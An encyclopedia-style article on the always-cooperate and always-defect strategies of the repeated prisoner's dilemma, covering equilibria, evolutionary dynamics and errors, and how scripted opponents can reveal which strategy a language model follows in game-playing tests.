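# Always cooperate and always defect: the two unconditional strategies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and how they are used to measure language models

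## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its two unconditional strategies

Always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) are the two simplest strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player who follows ALLC cooperates in every round, and one who follows ALLD defects in every round, whatever the other player has done. Game theorists have long used both as baselines for strategies that respond to the other player's moves.

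Researchers now also use a written prompt to describe the game to a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, and ask it for a move. After each round they show the model the moves so far and ask again, as Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani did in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025).

### A single round

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), at the same time and without talking. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The usual numbers are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980. In the table, the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

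| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3; if the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The familiar story about prisoners has the same structure. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately, and each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

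A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, whatever the exact numbers. The inequalities T > R and P > S make defection the better move, and R > P makes mutual defection worse for both players than mutual cooperation. The game can also use penalties, which players try to keep low. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets 10.

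A second condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the game repeats. With the usual numbers, two players who take turns exploiting each other alternate between earning 5 and 0. They average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 each would earn from steady cooperation. If T were 7, taking turns would average 3.5. Steady cooperation would then no longer be the best joint strategy, and an occasional defection might be part of a friendly arrangement.

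### Repetition, and how the game ends

In the repeated game, the same two players play multiple rounds, each sees all the earlier moves, and each player's score is the sum of their payoffs across rounds. Defecting can now reduce a player's later payoffs, because the other player may defect in response. Whether this should deter defection depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

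Suppose both players know the game has exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect there, as they would in a single-round game. In round nine, both expect a defection in round ten whatever they do, so cooperating gains them nothing, and they defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. ALLD against ALLD is therefore the only pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other at every point the game could reach.

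The argument rests on strong assumptions about the players, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains. Each must be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain of it. Each must also remain certain after a long run of mutual cooperation, which the theory rules out. In practice, people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

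In the other design, the game ends at random. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is twenty when δ is 0.95, the value Singh and colleagues used in one of their settings. The players never know that a round is the last, so they can't use backward induction. If both know some upper limit on the length, they can use it again, starting from that limit. When δ is close to zero, the game is effectively a single round. When δ is high enough, cooperative pairs of strategies can be equilibria, though ALLD remains a best reply to itself.

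### What a strategy is

A move is what a player does in one round, while a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every history the player could face, including histories that never occur in the actual game. In comments from the early 1950s that Roth (1993) reprints in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, John Nash described a strategy as "a complete program of action" that also fixes how the player will respond to the other side's moves. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) likewise distinguishes an action, which concerns one encounter, from a strategy, which concerns behaviour over many.

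A strategy specifies a move for every point at which a player could have to choose. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a three-round game has 21 such points: one at the start, four after the first round and sixteen after the second. With two possible moves at each point, there are 2^21 strategies, or just over two million, not counting those that involve chance. A ten-round game has 349,525 such points. ALLC and ALLD are full strategies in this sense because each specifies a move at every point, even though that move is always the same.

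A strategy can also give a probability of cooperating instead of a definite move. For example, a player might cooperate with a probability of 90 percent each round, whatever the other player does. ALLC and ALLD are the extremes of this kind of strategy, with probabilities of 100 percent and zero.

A strategy is also different from an average rate of cooperation. A player who cooperates in half of all rounds might be tossing a coin, alternating between cooperation and defection, or copying another player who defects half the time. Han and colleagues raise this as a problem with much existing work, which reports how often players cooperate but not what rule produced their moves.

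### Five strategies, move by move

Most comparisons set ALLC and ALLD beside three conditional strategies, in which a player's next move depends on earlier moves. A player using tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player using grim trigger (GRIM) cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good. A player using win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also known as Pavlov, cooperates first, then cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. This is the same as repeating the last move after a win (a payoff of 5 or 3) and changing it after a loss (a payoff of 1 or 0), which gives the strategy its name.

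ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS are all memory-one strategies, which use at most the two moves of the previous round (ALLC and ALLD use neither). Five entries therefore describe each strategy completely. The column headings list the player's own move first.

| Strategy | First move | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D |
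| TFT | C | C | D | C | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | C |

*Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games* (2014) writes such rows as codes, with TFT as C|CDCD. The first letter is the opening move, and it matters as much as the others. The scripted strategies in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) include a "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which differs from TFT only in opening with a defection. Two players using it defect forever, whereas two TFT players cooperate forever.

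TFT and WSLS make the same moves until the player has defected at least once. Against an ALLD player, a TFT player cooperates once and then always defects, while a WSLS player cooperates every second round.

An ALLC player never defects, so it never uses the two columns that begin with its own defection. Of the 32 possible codes of this kind, four always cooperate against every opponent and another four always defect. Counting each group of four as one strategy leaves 26 that differ in actual play, a count the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its account of simulations by Bruce Linster.

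The idle entries come into use when a player makes an execution error, a move that departs from the strategy. Without errors, ALLC is indistinguishable from C|CCDD, the rule "cooperate first, then repeat your own last move". After one accidental defection, the ALLC player returns to cooperation at once, while the C|CCDD player defects until its next error.

Errors are also why GRIM needs a longer memory. Its next move depends on whether the other player has ever defected, which may have happened many rounds ago. Suppose the other player defects in round one and the GRIM player defects in round two, but in round three the GRIM player cooperates by mistake and the other player cooperates too. Round three then looks the same as it would if nobody had ever defected. GRIM still requires defection in round four, but a rule based only on the previous round cannot distinguish the two histories.

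*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies a memory-one version of GRIM, in which a player cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation. If the player opens with cooperation and nobody errs, this version makes the same moves as GRIM, because the player's own last defection shows that the trigger has gone off. With errors, the two strategies can differ. After the slip just described, the memory-one player would forgive, whereas a GRIM player would not. After accidentally defecting against a faithful partner, the memory-one player would also keep defecting, which a GRIM player would not do because the partner had done nothing to provoke it.

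### Cooperating often, cooperating unconditionally, defecting first

The cooperation rate is the fraction of a player's moves that are cooperative. A player can have a high rate without playing ALLC. For example, a TFT player cooperates in all ten rounds of a ten-round game against an ALLC player, but if the partner had defected in any round before the last, the TFT player would have defected in the next one.

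An unconditional cooperator follows a rule of cooperating whatever the other side does, which its moves can reveal only after the other side defects. In ten rounds against ALLD, an ALLC player cooperates ten times, while a TFT player cooperates only in the first round.

A player's cooperation rate doesn't show who defected first. Axelrod called a strategy "nice" if a player who follows it is never the first to defect. The TFT player in the previous example, who defected in nine rounds out of ten, was nice throughout because the opponent had defected in the opening round. A player who cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when the partner can no longer respond, has a cooperation rate of 90 percent but was the first to defect.

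Of the five strategies here, only ALLD is not nice. If two players each use any of the other four and make no errors, they will cooperate in every round, so an observer cannot tell from their moves alone which strategy each is using.

### Origins

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and ran it as an experiment in January 1950. Two of their colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played it a hundred times for pennies. The payoffs were unequal. According to Roth, constant mutual defection would have earned the two players nothing and 50 cents, and constant mutual cooperation 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents. These totals and the payoff table imply that neither player made the same move all hundred times, so the first recorded players of the game followed neither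 ALLC nor ALLD.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the equilibrium theory that Nash had recently proposed, which predicted defection throughout. Nash objected that a hundred rounds between the same two people amount to one long game. He described a pair of strategies in which each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. This strategy is now known as GRIM, and Nash described it some thirty years before Axelrod's tournaments. He added that the pair would be in equilibrium if the game had no fixed end. Flood (1958) published the work in a journal article, *Some Experimental Games*. Another mathematician, Albert Tucker, came up with the story about the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

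Interest grew sharply after Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. TFT, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, scored highest, and the eight nice programs took the top eight places. Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 entries. The entrants all knew the results of the first, and TFT won again.

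Later work has made theorists more careful about what those victories prove, because a strategy's score depends heavily on which other strategies take part. Organisers held several tournaments in 2004 and 2005 for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that TFT came fourteenth out of fifty in the tournament closest to his original design.

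## How the two strategies fare against others

Three strategies are enough to show how much a score depends on who else takes part. The table gives the expected total for the player using the row's strategy, assuming the usual payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9, which makes a game last ten rounds on average.

| | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
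| **ALLD** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Most of these totals are a single payoff multiplied by ten, because the two players repeat the same pair of moves throughout. The moves change only when ALLD meets TFT. In the first round, the ALLD player earns 5 and the TFT player earns 0. Both then defect and earn 1 a round for nine more rounds on average, which brings the totals to 14 and 9.

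An ALLD player never earns less than its opponent and a TFT player never earns more, but which of them collects more points overall depends on the other players. If each strategy plays the other two and a copy of itself, as in Axelrod's tournaments, ALLD comes first with 74 points, ahead of TFT with 69 and ALLC with 60. ALLD gets 50 of its points from the ALLC player. If a second TFT player replaces ALLC, ALLD drops to 38 points, while both TFT players score 69. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, likewise argue that Axelrod's results would have been very different under other tournament rules, because TFT can't win any single match.

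### Which pairs are equilibria

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can earn more by switching alone. Against an ALLD player, the most anyone can earn in a round is 1 point, by defecting. Cooperating earns one point less and doesn't change what the ALLD player does in later rounds. ALLD is therefore a best reply to ALLD, and mutual ALLD is an equilibrium at every continuation probability.

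Mutual ALLC is not an equilibrium at any continuation probability. An ALLC player keeps cooperating whatever happens, so the other player can defect without losing anything later, and earns 5 instead of 3 in every round. In a game expected to last 10 rounds, switching from ALLC to ALLD raises the expected total from 30 to 50. In shorter games both totals shrink, but they stay in the ratio of 3 to 5.

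ALLD is thus the best reply to both unconditional strategies, because neither responds to what the other player does. Cooperating can raise a player's total payoff only if the opponent's later moves depend on it. GRIM makes that dependence as strong as possible, so it can be used to find how long a game must last, on average, before cooperation can be an equilibrium.

Suppose the opponent plays GRIM and the continuation probability is δ. Cooperating in every round earns R/(1 − δ) in expectation. A player who defects in the first round earns T once. The GRIM player then defects for good, so the best the defector can do is to keep defecting, which adds δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

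R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each later round, so one further round, on average, cancels the gain. When the chance of another round is 0.5, both plans earn an average of 6 points; when it is 0.9, cooperating earns 30 and defecting earns 14. Waiting a few rounds before the first defection doesn't help, because the chance of another round is always the same and the player faces the same comparison in every round.

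Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues reach the same threshold for TFT against ALLD in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. They express it as a number of rounds. The game must last more than (T − P)/(R − P) rounds on average, which is two here. TFT needs a slightly longer game to be an equilibrium against every possible strategy, because it forgives. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against TFT earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds. At δ = 0.9 alternating earns about 26, less than steady cooperation does, so mutual TFT is an equilibrium too.

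When δ is high enough, there are infinitely many equilibria. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) cites the folk theorem, which holds that these equilibria can produce any pair of payoffs in which both players get at least what mutual defection would give them. Equilibrium analysis therefore rules out mutual ALLC but doesn't predict which of the remaining outcomes will occur.

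### When the last round is known

GRIM deters defection only because another round may always follow. In a game of exactly ten rounds, two GRIM players would earn 30 each, but one who defects in round ten earns 32, since the other has no chance to respond. If both plan to defect in round ten, they earn 28 each, and a player who starts in round nine instead earns 30. Starting one round earlier than the opponent always gains 2 points, and this incentive disappears only when both players defect from the first round and earn 10 each.

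This backward induction assumes certainty about the other player, so a small doubt is enough to overturn its conclusion. A player might believe that the opponent is probably playing ALLD but may be playing TFT. Playing TFT for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth would earn 32 against TFT and 9 against ALLD, while playing ALLD throughout would earn 14 against TFT and 10 against ALLD. The cooperative plan has the higher expected score if the chance of meeting TFT is above one in nineteen.

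The players must also be able to tell when they have reached the last round. García and van Veelen discuss strategies written as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. ALLC and ALLD each need one state and TFT needs two, but a machine that cooperates until round ten and then defects needs enough states to count the rounds. If the rules allow too few states for counting, the induction can't begin, and pairs other than mutual ALLD may be equilibria even in a game of fixed length.

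### How defectors get back in

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population, whereas equilibrium analysis considers whether one player would switch. Members of the population meet at random, and strategies that earn more than the average become more common. This can represent biological reproduction or people copying whoever does well. In the standard model, the replicator equation, each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population average.

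In a population of only ALLC and ALLD players, the ALLD players earn more whatever the proportions, and the cooperators die out. If instead a fraction y plays TFT and the rest play ALLD, a TFT player expects to earn 30y + 9(1 − y) points and an ALLD player 14y + 10(1 − y). TFT players earn more once y exceeds 1/17, or about 6 percent. Below that, they meet each other too rarely to make up for the point they lose to each defector. Nowak and colleagues call this fraction an invasion barrier.

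Once the defectors have gone, ALLC and TFT players cooperate in every round and earn 30 each, whoever they meet. Selection can't tell them apart, so chance alone moves their proportions. Biologists call this neutral drift. It matters because the two strategies treat a newcomer very differently. Let z be the fraction of ALLC players and suppose a single ALLD player arrives. It expects 50 from each ALLC player and 14 from each TFT player, for an average of

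50z + 14(1 − z) = 14 + 36z.

Apart from their rare meetings with the newcomer, the residents earn 30. The ALLD player does better than both if 14 + 36z > 30, or z > 4/9. ALLD therefore spreads if ALLC players make up more than 4/9 of the population, and fails below that share.

The same calculation for any continuation probability δ gives a threshold of 1 − δ*/δ for the share of ALLC players above which defectors can invade, where δ* is the GRIM threshold of 0.5. At δ = 0.5 the threshold is zero, so defectors can invade if there are any ALLC players. As δ approaches one, the threshold rises only to one half. Making the game longer therefore gives a mixed population limited protection, since defectors can still invade once more than half of the population cooperates unconditionally.

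ALLD can invade a population without taking it over. As ALLD players become common, TFT players lose less to them than ALLC players do, so TFT grows relative to ALLC, and ALLD may then decline. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) analyses this with the payoffs used here, in a game so long that the first round does not matter. From almost every starting point, ALLD dies out and the population settles on some mix of TFT and ALLC.

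They then subtract a small amount from TFT's payoff to account for the effort of watching the other player, which ALLC doesn't have to do. ALLC now earns slightly more than TFT whenever defectors are absent, so it replaces TFT steadily instead of by chance. ALLD eventually takes over the whole population, however small the amount subtracted. The hopeful result thus depended on ALLC and TFT earning exactly the same payoff when defectors are absent.

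### Cycles in finite populations

In an infinite population with no mutation, a strategy that dies out never returns. Nowak and colleagues instead model a population of fixed size N. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. A strategy with no advantage has a 1/N chance of spreading from one individual to the whole population. Selection favours a new strategy if its chance of doing so is higher than 1/N.

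By this standard a single TFT player can have an advantage in a population of defectors, although it earns less than they do at first. If payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and the population is large, selection favours TFT when the invasion barrier is below one third, and here it is 1/17. With the usual payoffs, the game must last more than 10.5 rounds for selection to favour TFT in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than three in a large population. The advantage can be slight. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with 100 players in which one TFT player takes over from ALLD with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer.

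If mutation keeps reintroducing all three strategies, the population cycles as TFT replaces ALLD, ALLC spreads among the TFT players, and ALLD invades the ALLC players. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found these cycles in finite populations. They also found that the population's average over time can be concentrated entirely on TFT, even though ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium in their model, meaning the only strategy that earns strictly more against itself than either of the others does against it. TFT would not meet that condition even without a cost, because ALLC would earn as much against TFT as TFT earns against itself. The model also charges TFT a complexity cost, as Toupo and colleagues later did, so ALLC earns more.

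Stable cycles can arise even when only one kind of mutation is possible. Imhof and colleagues let every strategy mutate into each of the others with equal probability. Toupo and colleagues tested the six possible mutations one at a time in an infinite population, for example letting TFT mutate into ALLC but not the reverse. Each mutation produced stable cycles for some combinations of the mutation rate and the cost of TFT, always in the order ALLD, TFT, ALLC. When the only mutation is from TFT to ALLC, ALLD wipes out the other two strategies if the cost is high and mutation is rapid, and even where a stable cycle exists, a population that starts close enough to ALLD stays there.

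García and Traulsen object to the choice of strategies, not the mathematics. Two of the three strategies cooperate with cooperators, so when selection is weak, cooperation looks common partly because the modeller included more cooperative strategies than defecting ones. They compared these three with the full set of strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move, using simulated populations mostly of 20 members. Cooperation still evolved with the full set, but less than the three strategies alone had suggested. Strategies that a modeller would normally leave out, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, could be about as common as ALLD. The objection applies to some extent to any population study, including more recent ones that use strategies written by language models.

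### What errors do

Everything so far assumes that players carry out their strategies without error. Suppose two TFT players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other defects in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. Only another error can break the pattern, and it may lead to mutual defection instead of restoring cooperation. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, calculate that in an endless game two TFT players average (R + S + T + P)/4 a round, or 2.25 with the usual payoffs, however rare the errors are.

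ALLC players keep cooperating after such errors. If each player errs in 1 percent of moves, the formulas in that paper give an ALLC player about 2.96 a round against TFT, compared with the 2.25 that TFT players earn from one another. Errors therefore break the tie with TFT in ALLC's favour, much as the complexity cost did. The effect is much smaller in short games. At that error rate, two players make an average of only 0.2 errors between them in ten rounds, and most pairs make none.

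Two WSLS players return to cooperation after an accidental defection. The player who erred earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, which counts as a loss, so both switch back to cooperation. With errors in 1 percent of moves, they average about 2.95 points each per round.

If a WSLS player instead defects by accident against an ALLC player, it earns 5, the ALLC player keeps cooperating, and the WSLS player keeps defecting until the next error. Over a long game, WSLS averages 4 a round and ALLC averages 1.5. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund drew attention to both properties in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). WSLS did unexpectedly well in their simulations, which included random mutation and strategies that cooperate with some probability. Exploiting ALLC players protects the population because it stops them from becoming common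 enough for defectors to invade.

This hurts WSLS against ALLD. It cooperates in every second round and earns only about 4.7 in a game with δ = 0.9, where TFT earns 9. ALLD earns about 31, slightly more than the 30 that each of two WSLS players earns against the other, so mutual WSLS is not quite an equilibrium with Axelrod's payoffs. In an endless game without errors, ALLD would average (T + P)/2 = 3 against WSLS, the same as mutual cooperation. If T were slightly lower, ALLD would earn less against WSLS than WSLS earns against itself.

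The 2007 paper puts these pieces together in large populations with small error rates and very rare mutations. It uses simpler payoffs, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b:

- With ALLD and TFT only, the population settles on TFT.
- With ALLC added, it settles on ALLD. ALLC readily takes over from TFT, and ALLD from ALLC, but in a large population a single TFT player almost never displaces ALLD.
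- With WSLS as well, it settles on WSLS if b is more than twice c, and on ALLD if b is less than that.

In a calculation for 10,000 players with c = 1, raising b from 2 to 2.5 cut ALLD's share from 92 percent to 3 percent and lifted WSLS from 6 percent to nearly 97. TFT stayed below 2 percent, and ALLC never rose above 0.1 percent. Without TFT, however, WSLS would need b to be at least three times c, because moving from ALLD to WSLS is harder directly than through TFT. The paper credits this view of TFT as a catalyst rather than the end point to simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992.

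This differs from the 2005 result. The same three strategies, ALLC, ALLD and TFT, led to a population mostly of TFT players in a model without errors, but to a population of ALLD players in a model of an endless game with errors. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) studied mixtures of strategies that respond only to the previous round and found that the level of cooperation can keep rising and falling, either periodically or chaotically.

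### No strategy is safe for good

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a small group of players using any other strategy always does worse in a population that has adopted it. The newcomers must earn less against the residents than the residents earn against each other. If those payoffs are equal, the newcomers must earn less against each other than the residents earn against newcomers.

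ALLC fails this test against ALLD. TFT fails it against ALLC, since both strategies earn 30 against themselves and each other. ALLD passes against the other two strategies in the table, which earn less against it than it earns against itself. It fails against suspicious TFT, a TFT variant that opens with a defection and is not in the table. Suspicious TFT always defects against ALLD and against itself, so it earns 10 in each of these meetings, as ALLD does, and can drift into a population of defectors.

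Suspicious TFT can then allow a cooperative strategy to spread, such as one that defects only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. Against suspicious TFT, this strategy loses the first round but cooperates again, and both players then cooperate for the rest of the game, which earns it a total of 27. Against ALLD it earns 8.1. If just over a tenth of the population plays suspicious TFT and the rest plays ALLD, the new strategy earns more than either. Defection can therefore give way after drift, as cooperation did at 4/9.

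Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy that involves no chance, called a pure strategy, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game. They concluded that this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about how reciprocity evolves. García and van Veelen add that, with enough repetition, every equilibrium can be overturned in two steps. First a harmless new strategy spreads by chance, and then its presence allows another to invade that couldn't have done so alone. They expect populations to keep moving between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated the strategies become.

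The theorem holds only if players never make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be stable if every player has some chance of erring, provided the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors eventually produce every sequence, so a newcomer can't differ from the established strategy only in situations that never arise. ALLD meets this condition because the best response to a player who will always defect is to defect, whatever has happened before. Suspicious TFT now scores worse than ALLD in a population of ALLD players, because it answers an accidental cooperation with a deliberate one and loses a point. ALLC can't meet the condition, with or without errors.

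### Exposure and protection

For a single player, the two unconditional strategies are opposite extremes. The table shows expected totals when players make no errors, again with δ = 0.9.

| Strategy | Against ALLD | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0 | 30 |
| WSLS | 4.7 | 30 |
| TFT | 9 | 30 |
| GRIM | 9 | 30 |
| ALLD | 10 | 10 |

ALLC keeps cooperating however often the other player defects, so it serves as the reference point for full exposure to exploitation. Against ALLD it scores 0, the lowest total the game allows. ALLD earns at least 1 in every round against any opponent, which makes it the reference point for full protection. No strategy can guarantee more than that, because the opponent may be playing ALLD.

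With that protection, an ALLD player gives up most of what it could have earned through cooperation. It scores 20 points less than mutual cooperation would bring against a copy of itself, and 16 less against TFT. TFT and GRIM score only one point less than ALLD against a defector, and they keep all the gains from mutual cooperation. Against ALLC, ALLD has nothing to protect itself from, and the same constant defection that limits its losses to a defector earns it 50 points while ALLC gets nothing.

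## Designing a test that can reveal an unconditional player

The scores above were calculated from known strategies. A researcher testing a language model has to infer the strategy from a record of moves, and the record contains only the situations that happened to arise. If a player cooperates for ten rounds with a partner who never defects, it may be following ALLC, TFT, GRIM or WSLS. Han and colleagues match ten-round records against ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS. They conclude that no method can separate the three cooperative rules from a record like this, and they report all three as possible.

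Constant defection is just as ambiguous. A player that always defects against a partner that also always defects may be following ALLD or suspicious TFT, which would have cooperated in the round after the partner did. Later analysis can't distinguish the strategies unless the partner makes moves to which they respond differently.

### Three moves that separate five strategies

A single defection by the partner separates ALLC from TFT, GRIM and WSLS, all of which defect in the next round. Two further moves by the partner, cooperation and then another defection, separate those three from one another, as the table shows.

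| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | D | C | D | either |
| ALLC | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | D | C | D |
| GRIM | C | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | D | D | C |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D |

In round 3, the TFT player copies the partner's return to cooperation. The WSLS player keeps defecting because it has just earned 5, and the GRIM player keeps defecting because the partner once defected. The partner also defects in round 3, so the WSLS player returns to cooperation in round 4, while the GRIM player keeps defecting. Distinguishing all three strategies takes at least four rounds, because they make the same moves in rounds 1 and 2 whatever the partner does, and the two possible moves in round 3 can separate them into only two groups.

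A suspicious TFT script makes these three moves against a TFT, GRIM or WSLS player. Four rounds against it are enough to tell all five strategies apart if the player makes no errors. It is one of the thirteen scripted opponents in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

However, the test rules out only the strategies on the list. A player who cooperates until the partner has defected three times would also cooperate in all four rounds. The partner would have to defect more often to exclude that rule, and there is always another rule that tolerates more defections. So no finite game can prove that a player follows ALLC, although it can show that a player does not.

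### Self-play and other models

In self-play, a model plays a copy of itself. Two copies of a nice strategy (one that never defects first) never face a defection, and two copies of ALLD never face cooperation. Self-play can show how the model responds to the missing move only if an error or some difference between the copies produces it.

Waiting for errors to reveal a player's strategy can take a long time. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) considers an observer who tries to infer a memory-one strategy by watching others play it. The observer can identify eight strategies from a modest number of observations. Identifying the others may take far more observations than one divided by the error rate, or far more than 100 if players err in 1 percent of moves. With fewer observations, several candidates can remain. In two of the paper's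 cases, three remain and the observer has no reason to prefer any of them.

Han and colleagues used only self-play, but told each copy that it was cooperative or selfish. In two of the four pairings, the copies received different instructions, which makes unequal moves more likely. But the provocations then depend on the instructions as well as the model.

Using a different model as the opponent also adds variety, but it makes results harder to compare. If model A cooperates with model B but model C doesn't, B may have played differently against each. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses scripted opponents partly to avoid this, on the grounds that every model then faces the same opponent behaviour. That is literally true of ALLC and ALLD, but a TFT script's moves depend on what the model does, even though its rule stays the same.

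The next table shows which of the five strategies each kind of opponent can separate when nobody makes an error.

| Opponent | What its moves can separate |
|---|---|
| A copy of the player | ALLD from the other four |
| ALLC, TFT or GRIM script | ALLD from the other four |
| ALLD script | ALLC, WSLS and ALLD from one another and from TFT and GRIM, which look alike |
| Random moves | All five, if the game is long enough |
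| Suspicious TFT script | All five, in four rounds |

The number of rounds needed depends on how often the random opponent defects. If it cooperates with probability 0.9, there is a 39 percent chance that it won't defect in the first nine rounds of a ten-round game, and a defection in the tenth comes too late for a response. In a 100-round game, the chance that it won't defect in the first 99 rounds is about three in 100,000.

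*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) combines several of these designs. A model plays ten-round games against TFT, random, ALLC and ALLD scripts and against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs and 30 runs per condition. All four scripts are in the table above, so together they can separate the five strategies, although separating TFT from GRIM depends on the random opponent.

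### ALLC and ALLD as opponents

An ALLC script tests whether a player will exploit a partner who never retaliates. Each defection earns the player 2 points more than cooperation would and lowers the script's score by 3. A player following ALLC, TFT, GRIM or WSLS would never start defecting against it. A defection in the first round may only be caution, but a player who starts defecting after enough rounds to see that the partner always cooperates is exploiting it.

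An ALLD script tests whether a player can be exploited. Each time the player cooperates, it earns 1 point less than if it had defected, and the script earns 4 more. The first round is again of little use, since TFT and GRIM also open with cooperation. A player that cooperates in about half the rounds may be playing WSLS, so the order of the moves matters as well as their number. A player that still cooperates after a long run of defections is behaving as ALLC would.

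A player that defects against both scripts may be following ALLD, or it may be choosing the best reply to each opponent, which is defection in both cases. Random opponents don't help, because they don't respond to the player either. To tell the two apart, the test needs a script that rewards cooperation, such as TFT or GRIM, in a game long enough for cooperation to earn more points than defection. An ALLD player will still defect, while a player that recognises the opponent and plays for points will cooperate.

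*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for artificial agents, includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one partner defects until the player punishes it, then switches to TFT. An ALLC player never punishes it, so it keeps losing. A player who punishes and then cooperates again can reach mutual cooperation, while an ALLD player ends up in mutual defection.

The same collection shows why a sensible player may not probe. One partner stops cooperating for good after a single defection, and another tolerates some defection first. The player can only tell them apart by defecting, which would end cooperation with the stricter partner, so the designers judge it better in practice to cooperate. Steady cooperation in a test may therefore reflect caution rather than a rule of always cooperating.

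### Random opponents from hostile to friendly

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested three models that are now old: Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1 across opponents, and played each game 100 times. The prompt asked the model to get as many points as possible in the long run.

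A strategy that ignores the other player has the same cooperation rate against all of these opponents. On a graph of the player's cooperation rate against the opponent's, ALLC is a flat line at 100 percent and ALLD is a flat line at zero. None of the three models produced a flat line. Llama 2 rarely cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than about 40 percent of the time, and its rate rose most steeply when the opponent's was between 60 and 70 percent. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds with opponents that mostly defected, and it did not always cooperate even with one that never defected.

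Llama 3 is the clearest example of the identification problem. It cooperated almost all the time with an opponent that always cooperated, so a test with only that opponent could not have distinguished it from an ALLC player. With every other opponent, including those that defected only rarely, it cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. GRIM would produce much the same pattern. In a 100-round game against an opponent that cooperates 90 percent of the time, a GRIM player cooperates for about ten rounds on average and then defects for the rest.

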